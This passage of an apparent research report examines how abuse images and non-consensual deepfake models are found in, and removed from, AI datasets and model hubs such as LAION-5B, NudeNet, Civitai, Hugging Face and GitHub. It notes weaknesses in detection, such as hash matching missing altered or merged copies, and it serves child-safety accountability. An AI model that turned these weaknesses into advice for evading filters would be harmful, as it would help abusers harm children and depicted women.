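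But a dataset maker needs access to the hash lists. In mattmdjaga's Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member wrote that the organisation did not seem to have all of NCMEC's hashes. LAION obtained large lists from the IWF and the Canadian centre in early 2024, after the scandal.

LAION's leaders published LAION-5B knowing that its filters might have failed. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how it handled illegal material. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that the team had tried to remove such things but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In 2023, before the Stanford study, LAION's founder Christoph Schuhmann told Bloomberg that he was unaware of any CSAM in the dataset but had not reviewed the data in great depth. Neither statement shows that anyone at LAION knew of particular abuse images.

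### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, one day before Stanford published the study. It had learned of the findings from Bloomberg and later complained that Stanford should have warned it directly. It also withdrew LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, and asked everyone who had a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links. Models already trained on the data remained in circulation.

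LAION first planned to restore its datasets in the second half of January, but it didn't release the cleaned version of LAION-5B until 30 August 2024. Deleting a few thousand lines from a list is easy, but publishing the result is dangerous because anyone with the old version can compare the two and use the missing lines to find abuse images. Thiel had begun the study expecting to help clean the dataset, but this problem led him to conclude that sites should stop offering it for download.

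LAION's *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (2024) reports that the suspect links were removed together with about 65 million other entries, so roughly one in 29,000 deletions is a suspect link. LAION also released a stricter version, which leaves out about 176 million entries, including most adult material.

LAION found the suspect links without having to open them. It compared hashes from outside organizations with file hashes it had originally computed in early 2023 to stop people from swapping the pictures behind its links.

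| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel, from the Stanford study | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. That is reasonable if it refers only to exact copies of images on these lists. But LAION goes too far in arguing that the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. The British and Canadian lists together matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 came only from Thiel's list. Those two lists held more than 16 million hashes from two of the leading child-protection bodies, yet they missed almost half of the links that LAION removed. Some of the missed links may have been false alarms,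 but the lists were clearly far from complete.

Exact hashes also miss altered copies. Websites often recompress pictures, which changes the file and may be why Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched only 1,714 links. The cleaned dataset contains no links that matched the lists as of July 2024, but LAION cannot rule out links to images that child-protection bodies identified later, or to resized copies of images they already knew.

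### NudeNet

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced a similar discovery in NudeNet, a much smaller dataset of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Developers use NudeNet to train software that detects nudity, which often serves as a safety filter. According to the centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, staff compared the pictures with known images, also reviewed pictures by hand, and found nearly 680 that they knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors.

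More than 120 of these showed victims whom the authorities had already identified or who were otherwise known. Nearly 70 focused on the genital or anal area of children who were, or appeared to be, prepubescent. The centre searched only for abuse images it already knew about, so the total could be higher. About one picture in 1,000 was on its list, while LAION removed about one link in 2.6 million. The two counts use different definitions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. NudeNet's makers had deliberately collected sexual pictures, whereas LAION had taken whatever was on the web.

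NudeNet had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, so the images stayed up for more than six years. The centre found over 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset's pictures and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who downloaded the dataset would have had abuse images on their own machines.

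Finding the images required someone with access to a list of known abuse images and a reason to check the dataset. The dataset's size does not explain the delay, because one person could look at 700,000 pictures for a second each in about five working weeks, and software could compare them with such a list much faster. After the Canadian centre sent a removal notice, the images it had identified disappeared from Academic Torrents.

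### What publishers check now

LAION advises other dataset makers to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations and use them to filter their data before release. The Canadian centre also recommends that distributors let users report abusive content in a dataset, and that university ethics boards ask researchers where their data come from.

*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star in January 2026, reports that Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they now search their training data for CSAM. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had found suspected material and reported it, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. A data scientist at Thorn described a big shift over the previous year in how many companies asked for help cleaning datasets.

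Amazon scanned its training data by comparing it with hashes of known abuse images, and deliberately set a loose threshold for what counted as a match. A loose threshold suits cleaning a dataset, because a company with billions of pictures can lose some harmless ones with almost no effect, but it works badly for reporting, because somebody has to check each false report. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and the vast majority came from Amazon. The company acknowledged "a high percentage of false positives".

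The reports also lacked the details needed to check them. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's complaint that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon said it lacked information about where the data came from. Pfefferkorn also points out that for six months the press and politicians had taken 380,000 of these reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, though none of them concerned AI-generated images. Amazon's numbers are therefore a poor measure of how much CSAM its data contained, although they are good evidence that it scans the data.

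Hash lists don't help with new images, so publishers need classifiers to find those. Until recently, publishers had little information about how well the classifiers worked. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier with test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that it caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test was realistic, a publisher who cleaned a dataset with this tool alone would miss about 39 of every 100 abuse images of Black children, compared with 10 to 16 for the other groups. Other makers don't publish such figures, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better.

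A more drastic option is to remove all pictures of children from the training data, so that a model cannot combine what it learns about children with what it learns from adult pornography. Cretu and seven co-authors (2025) tested this using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They found that current detectors cannot find every picture of a child in a dataset. Even when only a small percentage of these pictures remained, users could generate the stand-in pictures with only a few more attempts than on an unfiltered model.

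The five companies that described their scanning to Bloomberg are very large, and there is much less evidence about scanning by the small teams and individuals who publish datasets on hubs. Hugging Face told 404 Media in 2023 that it scans uploads after users share them, but that LAION-5B was harder to check because it contained only links. To check a dataset like that, a hub has to send the links to a service that fetches the pictures, as Thiel did. It also has to repeat the scan as child-protection bodies add images to their lists and the pictures behind the links change.

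## How much of the discovery depends on outsiders?

Outsiders reported the problem in nearly every case that has become public. The share of all removals that outsiders prompt is unknown, because the hubs publish too little about who found what. The best estimate depends on the type of file. Civitai itself probably finds more than half of the pictures it removes, but it relies on user reports to find models made for producing CSAM. Journalists, academics and non-profit groups may file only a small part of those reports.

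### Who found the known cases

| Case | Who raised it first | How | What the hub had done before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan on Hugging Face (2022) | Researchers and other users | Ran the public demonstration | Had no rule for such a model |
| LAION-5B, copied on Hugging Face (2022–23) | A user, then Champandard; Thiel confirmed it | Suspicious captions, then hash matching | Left the user's report unanswered for seven months |
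| Sexual images made on Civitai (2023) | 404 Media | Internal messages from a supplier | The supplier knew and kept working with Civitai |
| Models of real people on Civitai (until 2025) | 404 Media; two academic teams later counted them | Reporting, then counts of labels | Banned sexual images of real people, but not the models |
| Banned Civitai models on Hugging Face (2025) | 404 Media | A list of the deleted files | Required consent for sexual content |
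| NudeNet on Academic Torrents (2025) | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | Comparison with known abuse images | Had hosted it since 2019 |
| Models used to make CSAM, on Hugging Face | eSafety, the Australian regulator | Evidence of use in Australia | Banned sexual content involving minors |
| Tools for undressing named politicians, on Hugging Face (2026) | Transformer | The tools' stated purpose | Required consent for sexual content |
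| Image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face (2026) | Bouchaud and Semenzin | Code review, tests and decoys | Required consent for sexual content |

Journalists account for four of the nine cases, researchers for two, non-profit groups for two and a regulator for one.

In at least two cases, though, insiders knew about the problem before outsiders made it public. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* covers the 2023 case, in which internal messages showed that OctoML, which supplied Civitai's computing power, knew that some users were making sexual images of real people without consent and pornographic depictions of children. OctoML initially meant to keep Civitai as a customer, and cut ties only after 404 Media had published the story. Civitai also knew about the models of real people, since its own database had a field for them.

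It is less clear what Hugging Face knew about the undressing tools it hosted. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that a simple search for Spaces tagged as not safe for work brought them up. They also found posts on the site that ranked such tools by how well they preserved the victim's face. Hugging Face's staff could have run the same search, so they either had not looked or had seen the tools and left them up.

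### Why the public cases mislead

Outsiders made the discovery in all nine cases, but these cases are known from news articles, research papers and regulators' statements. When a moderator finds a harmful model and deletes it, there is usually no news story, so the nine cases may overstate how much discovery depends on outsiders.

Uneven press coverage can make outsiders' share of the discoveries look much larger than it is. Suppose a hub finds 900 harmful models and outsiders find another 100. If the press covers half of the outsiders' finds but only one in 100 of the hub's, the public will hear of 50 models found by outsiders and nine found by the hub. Outsiders would have found 85% of the publicly known models, but only 10% of all the models found.

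The same bias affects some outsiders too, because a user whose report gets a model deleted doesn't usually make the news either. So the public cases probably overstate the role of journalists and researchers, but they could overstate or understate the role of outsiders as a whole.

### What the hubs publish

Measuring outsiders' share of discoveries directly would require separate counts of the removals each hub made after a notice and those it made on its own initiative. Amazon, which is not a model hub, publishes similar data for CSAM. In its 2025 figures, it counts 676 notifications from child-protection hotlines across the company and 21,437 images that scanning software found in its photo storage service alone. The units differ, but Amazon's scanning clearly found far more than the hotlines did.

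Civitai's transparency report for 2024 does not separate discoveries by outsiders from the company's own. Users submitted 586,800 reports that year, and the company acted on 338,500 of them. It removed 730,000 images (1.8% of those published during the year) and 4,500 models (1.4%).

These totals still allow a rough estimate for images. If every report that Civitai acted on had led it to remove one image, reports would account for 46% of the removals, and Civitai would have found the other 54% itself. Civitai's true share could be lower, because one report about an account can lead to the removal of hundreds of images. It could also be higher, because many reports concern comments, models or images that somebody else has already reported. The same calculation doesn't work for models, because there were far more reports than removed models. The 4,500 removed models also include duplicate uploads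 and models that Civitai removed because the person depicted had asked.

There is better evidence about models that can produce sexual images of children. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected progress reports from companies that had made child-safety commitments to Thorn, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn did not audit the numbers. Civitai reported that it had:

- taken down 282 models after discovering that they could produce such material, 15 of which returned with safeguards added
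- removed 258 models optimised for producing CSAM
- blocked 380 attempts to upload models of that kind
- removed 19 tools for undressing people.

Civitai described the problematic models it had verified as "discovered via user reporting". Once staff confirm a report, they add the model's hash to an internal list. Software then blocks new uploads of the same file and checks the whole site for it every day. By this account, the 380 blocked uploads were copies of models that users had already reported.

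Civitai uses software to screen the names, tags and sample images of uploaded models for signs of minors, and its moderators periodically search titles and descriptions for undressing tools. But the company did not test what a new model could produce before hosting it, and it acknowledged that this might delay detection. It therefore depended almost entirely on outsiders to find harmful models whose pages looked harmless.

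Users filed 13,156 reports about models in connection with child sexual material, or about 47 for each of the 282 models taken down. Some reports were presumably duplicates and others mistaken. Civitai also requires evidence that the reported model generated the offending picture, which a user who found the picture elsewhere may not have.

GitHub's largest published category is copyright. In 2024 it took down 31,151 projects after processing 2,023 notices, according to its *Transparency Center*, while automated scanning detected five accounts. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,228 repositories in 2025. GitHub may depend less on outsiders to find abusive AI tools. It needs copyright owners to complain because it usually can't tell who owns a piece of code, but an undressing tool can often be identified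 from its own description. GitHub publishes data on abuse-related restrictions, but the headline totals don't separate AI tools from other projects.

The biggest gap in the data is Hugging Face. It told 404 Media in 2023 that it relied on its own scanning, community moderation and user reports, but no count of removals from any of these appears to be public.

European law should eventually help show how much discovery depends on outsiders. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The format separates moderation prompted by notices from moderation on a company's own initiative. Platforms must also submit their individual decisions, with reasons, to the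 Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The law exempts small companies, possibly including Civitai, which had 22 staff at the end of 2024. Hugging Face (2024) commented on the draft format, suggesting a script that would turn the data files into readable PDFs.

### Reports to NCMEC

American companies must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know of it, but they don't have to look for it. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists the number of reports from each company. Counts for later periods come from the model hubs.

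| Hub | Reports in 2023 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not listed | No public figure apparent |
| Civitai | Not listed | 333 to 598, April 2024 to April 2025 |
| GitHub | 1 | 16 in 2024 |

The figure for Civitai is a range because the company's counts may overlap. Civitai told Portnoff and Simpson that it had sent NCMEC 333 reports about material on its site. It also listed 191 reports about images that users had generated with its tools and 74 about pictures that users had uploaded to train LoRAs, but the 333 may already include some or all of these.

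According to the same 2023 list, the Stanford Internet Observatory, the university group behind the LAION-5B study, sent 5,027 reports, thousands of times as many as the three hubs combined. Most of these reports may have nothing to do with AI, though. The Observatory also studied other platforms, and it flagged only 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B. Assuming one report per entry, at least 1,800 reports concerned something else.

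A hub may report little CSAM because it hosts little or because it hardly searches for it. Limited searching explains at least part of Civitai's low count. As of April 2025, Civitai still wasn't comparing uploads with verified lists of known abuse images, though it was seeking access to PhotoDNA to do so. Report counts are also a poor measure of harmful models, because a hub can delete a LoRA made for producing CSAM without finding an abuse image to report.

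Across the internet, outsiders file very few reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts about 21.2 million reports from companies and 170,000 from the public, which is 0.8% of the total. Some of the companies' reports began with a complaint from a user, so the public's contribution is larger than that. Still, heavy dependence on outsiders does not seem inevitable. Social networks can use software to recognise known abuse pictures, but hubs have no comparably reliable way to recognise a harmful model that nobody has reported before.

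In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies said they had found in AI training data, not counting Amazon's reports. Journalists did not have to expose these datasets first. However, the companies were checking data for their own models, which is different from a hub checking datasets that strangers upload.

### Why incident databases don't settle it

Several organisations keep databases of harm caused by AI. Much of their material comes from the press, so a count of discoveries based on them would share the press's bias.

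The AI Incident Database, a public archive, has 18 reports on a single incident involving abuse material in the training data of image generators. One of them reproduces 404 Media's article about the Stanford study. Counting incidents instead of reports avoids counting this discovery 18 times, but it still misses anything a hub removed quietly.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on the AI Forensics audit. The entry, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, is based on press articles, and its summary and reasoning are marked as AI-generated. The reasoning repeats the press's confusion of the tools with the models behind them. It also treats the findings as evidence that Hugging Face's tools had produced sexual images of minors, although the audit recorded only requests for such images.

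Official documents can also make a single discovery look like several. On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive about the findings. The committee added that the code review covered nearly 500 Spaces, so the 3% with output checks amounts to about 15. The same day, Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reported that the European Commission was examining the findings. Both responses matter politically, but neither is independent evidence of how often outsiders find harm first.

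### Estimating what nobody has found

If a hub and a group of outsiders each kept a list of the harmful files they had found, the overlap between the lists could give an estimate of the total, including files that nobody has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. The formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of fish in both.

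In an example with invented numbers, outsiders find 200 harmful models, the hub finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The hub has therefore found 15% of the outsiders' models. If it is equally good at finding all other harmful models, its 150 finds are also 15% of the total, so the total is about 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different models, which leaves about 680 undiscovered. Outsiders have found 63% of the known models but only 20% of the estimated total. Because only 30 models are on both lists, chance alone could put the total anywhere between about 700 and 1,250.

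The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but hubs respond to news coverage. Engadget reports that Civitai added new moderation measures within days of 404 Media's December 2023 investigation. Suppose the hub in the example reads about the outsiders' work and removes another 70 models on their list. It now has 220 finds, 100 of them shared, so the formula gives 200 × 220 / 100 = 440, although the real total is still 1,000. If the hub copied the outsiders' whole list, the estimate would fall to 320, wrongly suggesting that nothing was left to find.

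The estimate is also too low if both sides search for the same obvious words, because they will find the same badly disguised models and miss the rest. It can be too high if the hub's list includes private files that outsiders could not see, since these reduce the overlap. A fair comparison would cover only public files and exclude whatever the hub learned from outsiders. The hub would have to record when and how it first heard of each model, and let someone compare its list with the outsiders'. No hub appears to have published such a record.

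## After a report, how much is taken down?

When outsiders report harmful files, hubs often delete some of them but tend to leave up much of the related material, such as the uploader's other models and copies on other accounts. A hub can therefore announce that it has removed the reported models while most of the material stays online.

### Five levels of completeness

Takedown completeness is the share of the violating items and their copies that is gone after a platform acts. The share depends on which items one counts, and there are five levels to choose from:

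- the items reported, meaning the files whose addresses the hub received
- the same uploader's other violating items
- identical copies on other accounts and hubs
- models derived from the reported ones
- copies that people have already downloaded.

In an invented example, a reporter sends a hub the addresses of ten LoRAs of real women, all from one account.

| Level | Violating files before | Removed | Completeness |
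|---|---|---|---|
| Items reported | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Same uploader's other items | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Identical copies | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Derived models | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Downloaded copies | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

Eighty of the 100 violating files that were online before the report are still online, not counting private downloads. Yet the hub can truthfully say that it removed 90% of the reported models.

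The levels also differ in how much work they take. A moderator who has opened a reported model can see the uploader's other public models with one click. To find identical copies on the same hub, the moderator has to compare file hashes.

Derived models are much harder to find. A user can merge a LoRA into a checkpoint by adding the LoRA's corrections to the checkpoint's weights. The new checkpoint draws the same woman as the LoRA without needing the LoRA file, and its hash matches nothing on the hub's list of banned files. Even saving the same weights with fewer decimal places changes the hash.

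A hub could trace a model's family tree if uploaders named the model they started from. But Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face specify a parent and over half have no documentation page. They propose software that infers a model's ancestry from its weights, but they say current methods take a lot of computation and work mostly on small models or in simplified settings. They also found that merged language models are often more popular than the models they came from. If the same happens with a harmful model, deleting only the parent would leave the more popular version online.

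Someone also has to decide which derived models break the rules. A checkpoint with a real woman's LoRA merged into it can still reproduce her face, so it breaks the same rule as the LoRA. A fine-tune of a general image model may generate only landscapes, and so break no rule, even if the hub had good reason to remove the original.

### Transformer's test on Hugging Face

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting thousands of models of real people. Users had moved many of them there from Civitai. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up more than a week later. Transformer's reporters looked for examples, which was easy because a public tool let anyone search the archived Civitai models and find them on Hugging Face.

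They found a model explicitly aimed at making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. A reverse image search of its preview pictures returned numerous pictures of her as a child. The model had been on the site for almost five months. A second model made videos of the same actress, and its description mentioned her dress in a film released when she was 15. Dozens of others had file names that openly described pornographic images of female celebrities.

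Shortly before publication, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked that any such content be reported on the site or by email. She did not answer questions about whether the company was searching for these models itself, or why it had done nothing since 404 Media's article.

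By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of the models on the list, but several were still accessible, including the video model. The company had not banned the prolific uploaders whose accounts Transformer had reviewed, although one mentioned the Civitai archive project in their profile. Transformer briefly searched again and found that the same accounts had many more models clearly meant for pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and influencers.

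Transformer doesn't report how many addresses it sent or how many models disappeared, so readers can't calculate the percentage removed. The test does show that some of the reported models stayed online, as did many other models from the same uploaders. The update describes the site only shortly after Hugging Face received the list, so the company may have removed more later.

The company may also have judged that some of the reported files broke no rule. The video model's file name, for example, did not mention pornography. But the file was in a directory full of models clearly meant for pornography, so a moderator who looked at the rest of the directory would have had little doubt about its purpose.

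A prominent article about thousands of models led to no visible removals in a week, while a list of addresses led to some within days. This timing suggests that Hugging Face was working through the listed addresses rather than looking for similar files, although this is only one case.

Checking the uploader's other models after a report could lead to many more removals. One account had published 975 of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, so a report about any of them could have led a moderator to the other 974. But many uploaders had only one such model, so the same check would have found no others.

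Even when a hub removes models thoroughly, copies remain on other sites. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from 41 days in early 2026 on a 4chan board where users ask strangers to make fake nudes. 63% of the models that users had shared through one archive site had disappeared from their original hub at least once, but people could still download them.

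That figure doesn't measure the share of deleted models that survive. People use an archive partly because it keeps what the hubs delete, so deleted models are bound to be common there. To measure that share, a researcher would have to start with a list of models a hub had deleted and search for each one elsewhere.

### Paid requests on Civitai

Civitai lets users post bounties, which offer Buzz, the site's currency, to whoever best fulfils a request. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, before Civitai banned models of real people. At the time, the site's rules allowed requests for a real person's likeness but not for sexual images of that person.

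To find the deepfake requests, the team had the language model GPT-4.1 label each bounty, and a person then checked every one it flagged. This left 323 requests for images or models of real people, 290 of which targeted women. In 24 of the 323, Civitai had given at least one example picture an adult rating. The true number may be higher, because GPT-4.1 would not process highly explicit pictures. For bounties with adult-rated examples, the team could give it only the title and description, so it would have missed people who were recognisable only from the pictures.

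Civitai's main visible response to such requests was a notice on the page that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed, with a way for the person depicted to ask for the bounty's removal. Ghosh and colleagues found this notice on 85.6% of the deepfake requests with work-safe examples (256 of 299) but on only 58.3% of those with adult ones (14 of 24). The second group is small, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 76%, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

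Civitai was thus least likely to show the warning where it mattered most. The 14 adult requests with the warning are arguably more telling than the ten without it, because Civitai had already marked them as involving a real person and rated an example picture on each page as adult. It could have found them for review with a simple search of its own records for that combination. Some might have been harmless, because the adult rating also covers graphic violence and an example picture needn't show the person requested.

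These percentages measure warnings. The study can't show a removal rate because the team could collect only bounties that were still public, not those Civitai had already deleted. The rate would be 89% if Civitai had deleted 200 explicit deepfake requests and missed these 24, but zero if it had deleted none.

Despite Civitai's May 2025 ban, both work-safe and explicit deepfakes still appeared to be on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper, published in 2026. This suggests the cleanup was incomplete, but they give no count of how many deepfakes remained.

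Deleting a bounty prevents further entries, but it doesn't remove what users have already made for it. About 61% of all bounties asked for a LoRA, and users had awarded the reward for 84% of all bounties by the time the team collected them. The hub has to find and delete any resulting LoRA separately, and anyone with a copy can keep using it after the bounty is deleted.

As with uploads, a minority of users posted many of the deepfake requests. The most active 20% of requesters posted about 56% of them, so checking a requester's other bounties would often have been worthwhile.

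### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

The evidence is better for datasets, because researchers usually say in their papers which data they used. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. Two of these were MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset for face recognition, and DukeMTMC, a Duke University dataset of video for tracking people across cameras. Their creators had withdrawn both in 2019, after an investigation raised ethical concerns about how they had collected the pictures and how others were using them. Neither case involved abuse material, but both are a good test of what withdrawal achieves.

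| What Peng and colleagues looked for | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset still available | Yes, on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None found |
| Derived datasets still available with original pictures | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, the full totals for 2020 would be about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC, including uses of their derivatives. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they had no systematic way to find every derived dataset. Some of the papers may describe work that began before the withdrawal, so not all of them are evidence that researchers ignored it.

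The withdrawal of DukeMTMC looks complete only if one searches for the original dataset and not its derivatives. Most people were using derivatives, and DukeMTMC's sampled uses outnumber those of MS-Celeb-1M, which was still available in full. The most popular derivative was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures cropped from the original videos. Researchers used it much more often than the videos themselves.

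The creators also did little to discourage further use. Microsoft told a reporter that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down because "the research challenge is over", which gave no one a reason to delete their copies. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating the university's ethics rules, but the explanation did not appear in official channels. DukeMTMC's old web address returned an error and MS-Celeb-1M's led to filler text, so a student who found a copy elsewhere might never have learned that anything was wrong.

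*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends leaving a clear notice where people used to find the data. Its example is Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, whose page on the research site Papers with Code carried a notice that it had been retracted and should not be used. A notice can't delete copies, but it gives reviewers and journals grounds to object. LAION did better than Microsoft in this respect because it publicly asked people to delete or clean their copies of LAION-5B, though it is unknown how many did.

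*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four GitHub projects were using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study by Peng and colleagues. Use may well have fallen as newer datasets replaced this one, but the drop is weak evidence of it because the two studies searched differently. In the later study, GitHub's own search returned only a repository for cleaning the data, so the researchers searched Google for the dataset's name together with "GitHub". They could easily have missed projects that Peng and colleagues had found.

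Similar material can also remain in a dataset that wasn't derived from the withdrawn one. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that CommonPool, another very large collection of pictures and captions, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same source. Removing an entry from LAION-5B leaves CommonPool and the original website unchanged. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down, a LAION team member replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

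One argument against withdrawing a dataset completely is that, if companies have already built products on it, researchers need access to study what those products learned. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between withdrawal and archiving. The argument is weak for abuse material, because a child-protection body can hold what investigators need without leaving it on a public site. It is stronger for a dataset like Tiny Images, whose main problems were offensive labels and a lack of consent.

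### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Models trained on a dataset keep working after the dataset is withdrawn. When Thiel published his findings on LAION-5B in December 2023, he also called on hubs to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that the aim was to make an older version disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet". Thiel was asking for removal from legitimate platforms, which is achievable even though recalling every copy is not.

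The main target was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway had released. Stanford had called this older, lightly filtered version the most popular model for making explicit images. It stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In August 2024, two AI safety experts asked Hugging Face why it was still available, and they described the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face's Tousignant did not answer directly, but said the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. Version 1.5 had more than six million downloads in the preceding month, more than any other image generator on the site. Probably far fewer people downloaded it, since one person or program can download a model many times.

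On 29 August 2024 the model disappeared from Hugging Face. Tousignant told the experts that Hugging Face had not removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked the company why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests that the questions contributed to the removal, but Runway never confirmed this.

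Runway removed the best-known copy from one hub, but Civitai still offered the model along with hundreds of derivatives. A Civitai spokesperson told the experts that the company did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. By then the Stanford study had been public for eight months. Civitai had also signed up to Thorn's child-safety principles, which, according to IEEE Spectrum, include removing models known to have been trained on CSAM.

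People had also already downloaded the model millions of times, and withdrawing it does not seem to have ended the use of related models. In early 2026, some 18 months after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, Cui and colleagues collected sexual images from the 4chan board. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each image, and attributed about 42% to the Stable Diffusion family. The family includes later versions, so the figure doesn't show how many people still used 1.5. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) likewise describes many older models trained without CSAM filtering as still readily available.

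Even if every hub had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, its users could have switched to another model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" across versions of Stable Diffusion. The searches returned more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models, only 128 for the 2.x models, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a later version. Stability AI had filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2.0, and people who make sexual images found that version unhelpful.

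The comparison suggests that filtering data before release can achieve more than withdrawing a model afterwards, though part of the gap could be because fewer people used 2.x for any purpose. Filtering can also be undone, because someone with the weights can train the model on the missing material.

Reducing misuse was only one reason for removing version 1.5. The experts who questioned Hugging Face also argued that any use of a model trained on abuse images harms the children in those images again, even if the output is innocent. By that argument, removal is worthwhile even though SDXL remains available, and a complete takedown would have to include the hundreds of models derived from version 1.5, regardless of what they produce. Someone who cares only about what a model can produce would judge each derivative separately.

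### Deepfake code on GitHub

GitHub has removed deepfake software since at least 2019, when it took down copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes from photos of women. The Daily Dot reported at the time that the app kept spreading on other sites. GitHub had no specific rule for such tools until it proposed one for public comment in April 2024, in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*.

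DeepFaceLab, a program for swapping faces in videos, shows how hard it is to define a complete takedown. The project's page calls it "the leading software for creating deepfakes". Its developer, iperov, archived the repository on 13 November 2024, which made it read-only, but anyone can still download the code. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed the project as archived, with 10,383 forks, which are copies that users made under their own accounts.

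Leaving DeepFaceLab up may be consistent with GitHub's rules, which allow general-purpose software unless its makers promote abuse. The project's page points to popular YouTube channels that use it, including one that imitates Tom Cruise. If GitHub decided that the project did break the rule, it would still have thousands of forks to check after deleting the original. GitHub has handled removals on that scale before, in response to copyright notices.

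GitHub can also make a project remove its links to harmful files, but the files themselves can stay online. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American campaign group, described such a case in a letter to Microsoft and GitHub. It said that in late 2022 GitHub suspended a very popular program for running Stable Diffusion. The program's page had linked to embeddings, small add-on files that steer a model towards a particular subject, and these helped users make sexual images of people who appeared to be minors. GitHub reinstated the program in early 2023 after the links were removed, but the group says that people could still reach the linked material.

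## Why do removed models and datasets come back?

Removed models come back when someone who kept a copy uploads it to a host that doesn't recognise it or doesn't forbid it. The largest documented case began in spring 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people and volunteers moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

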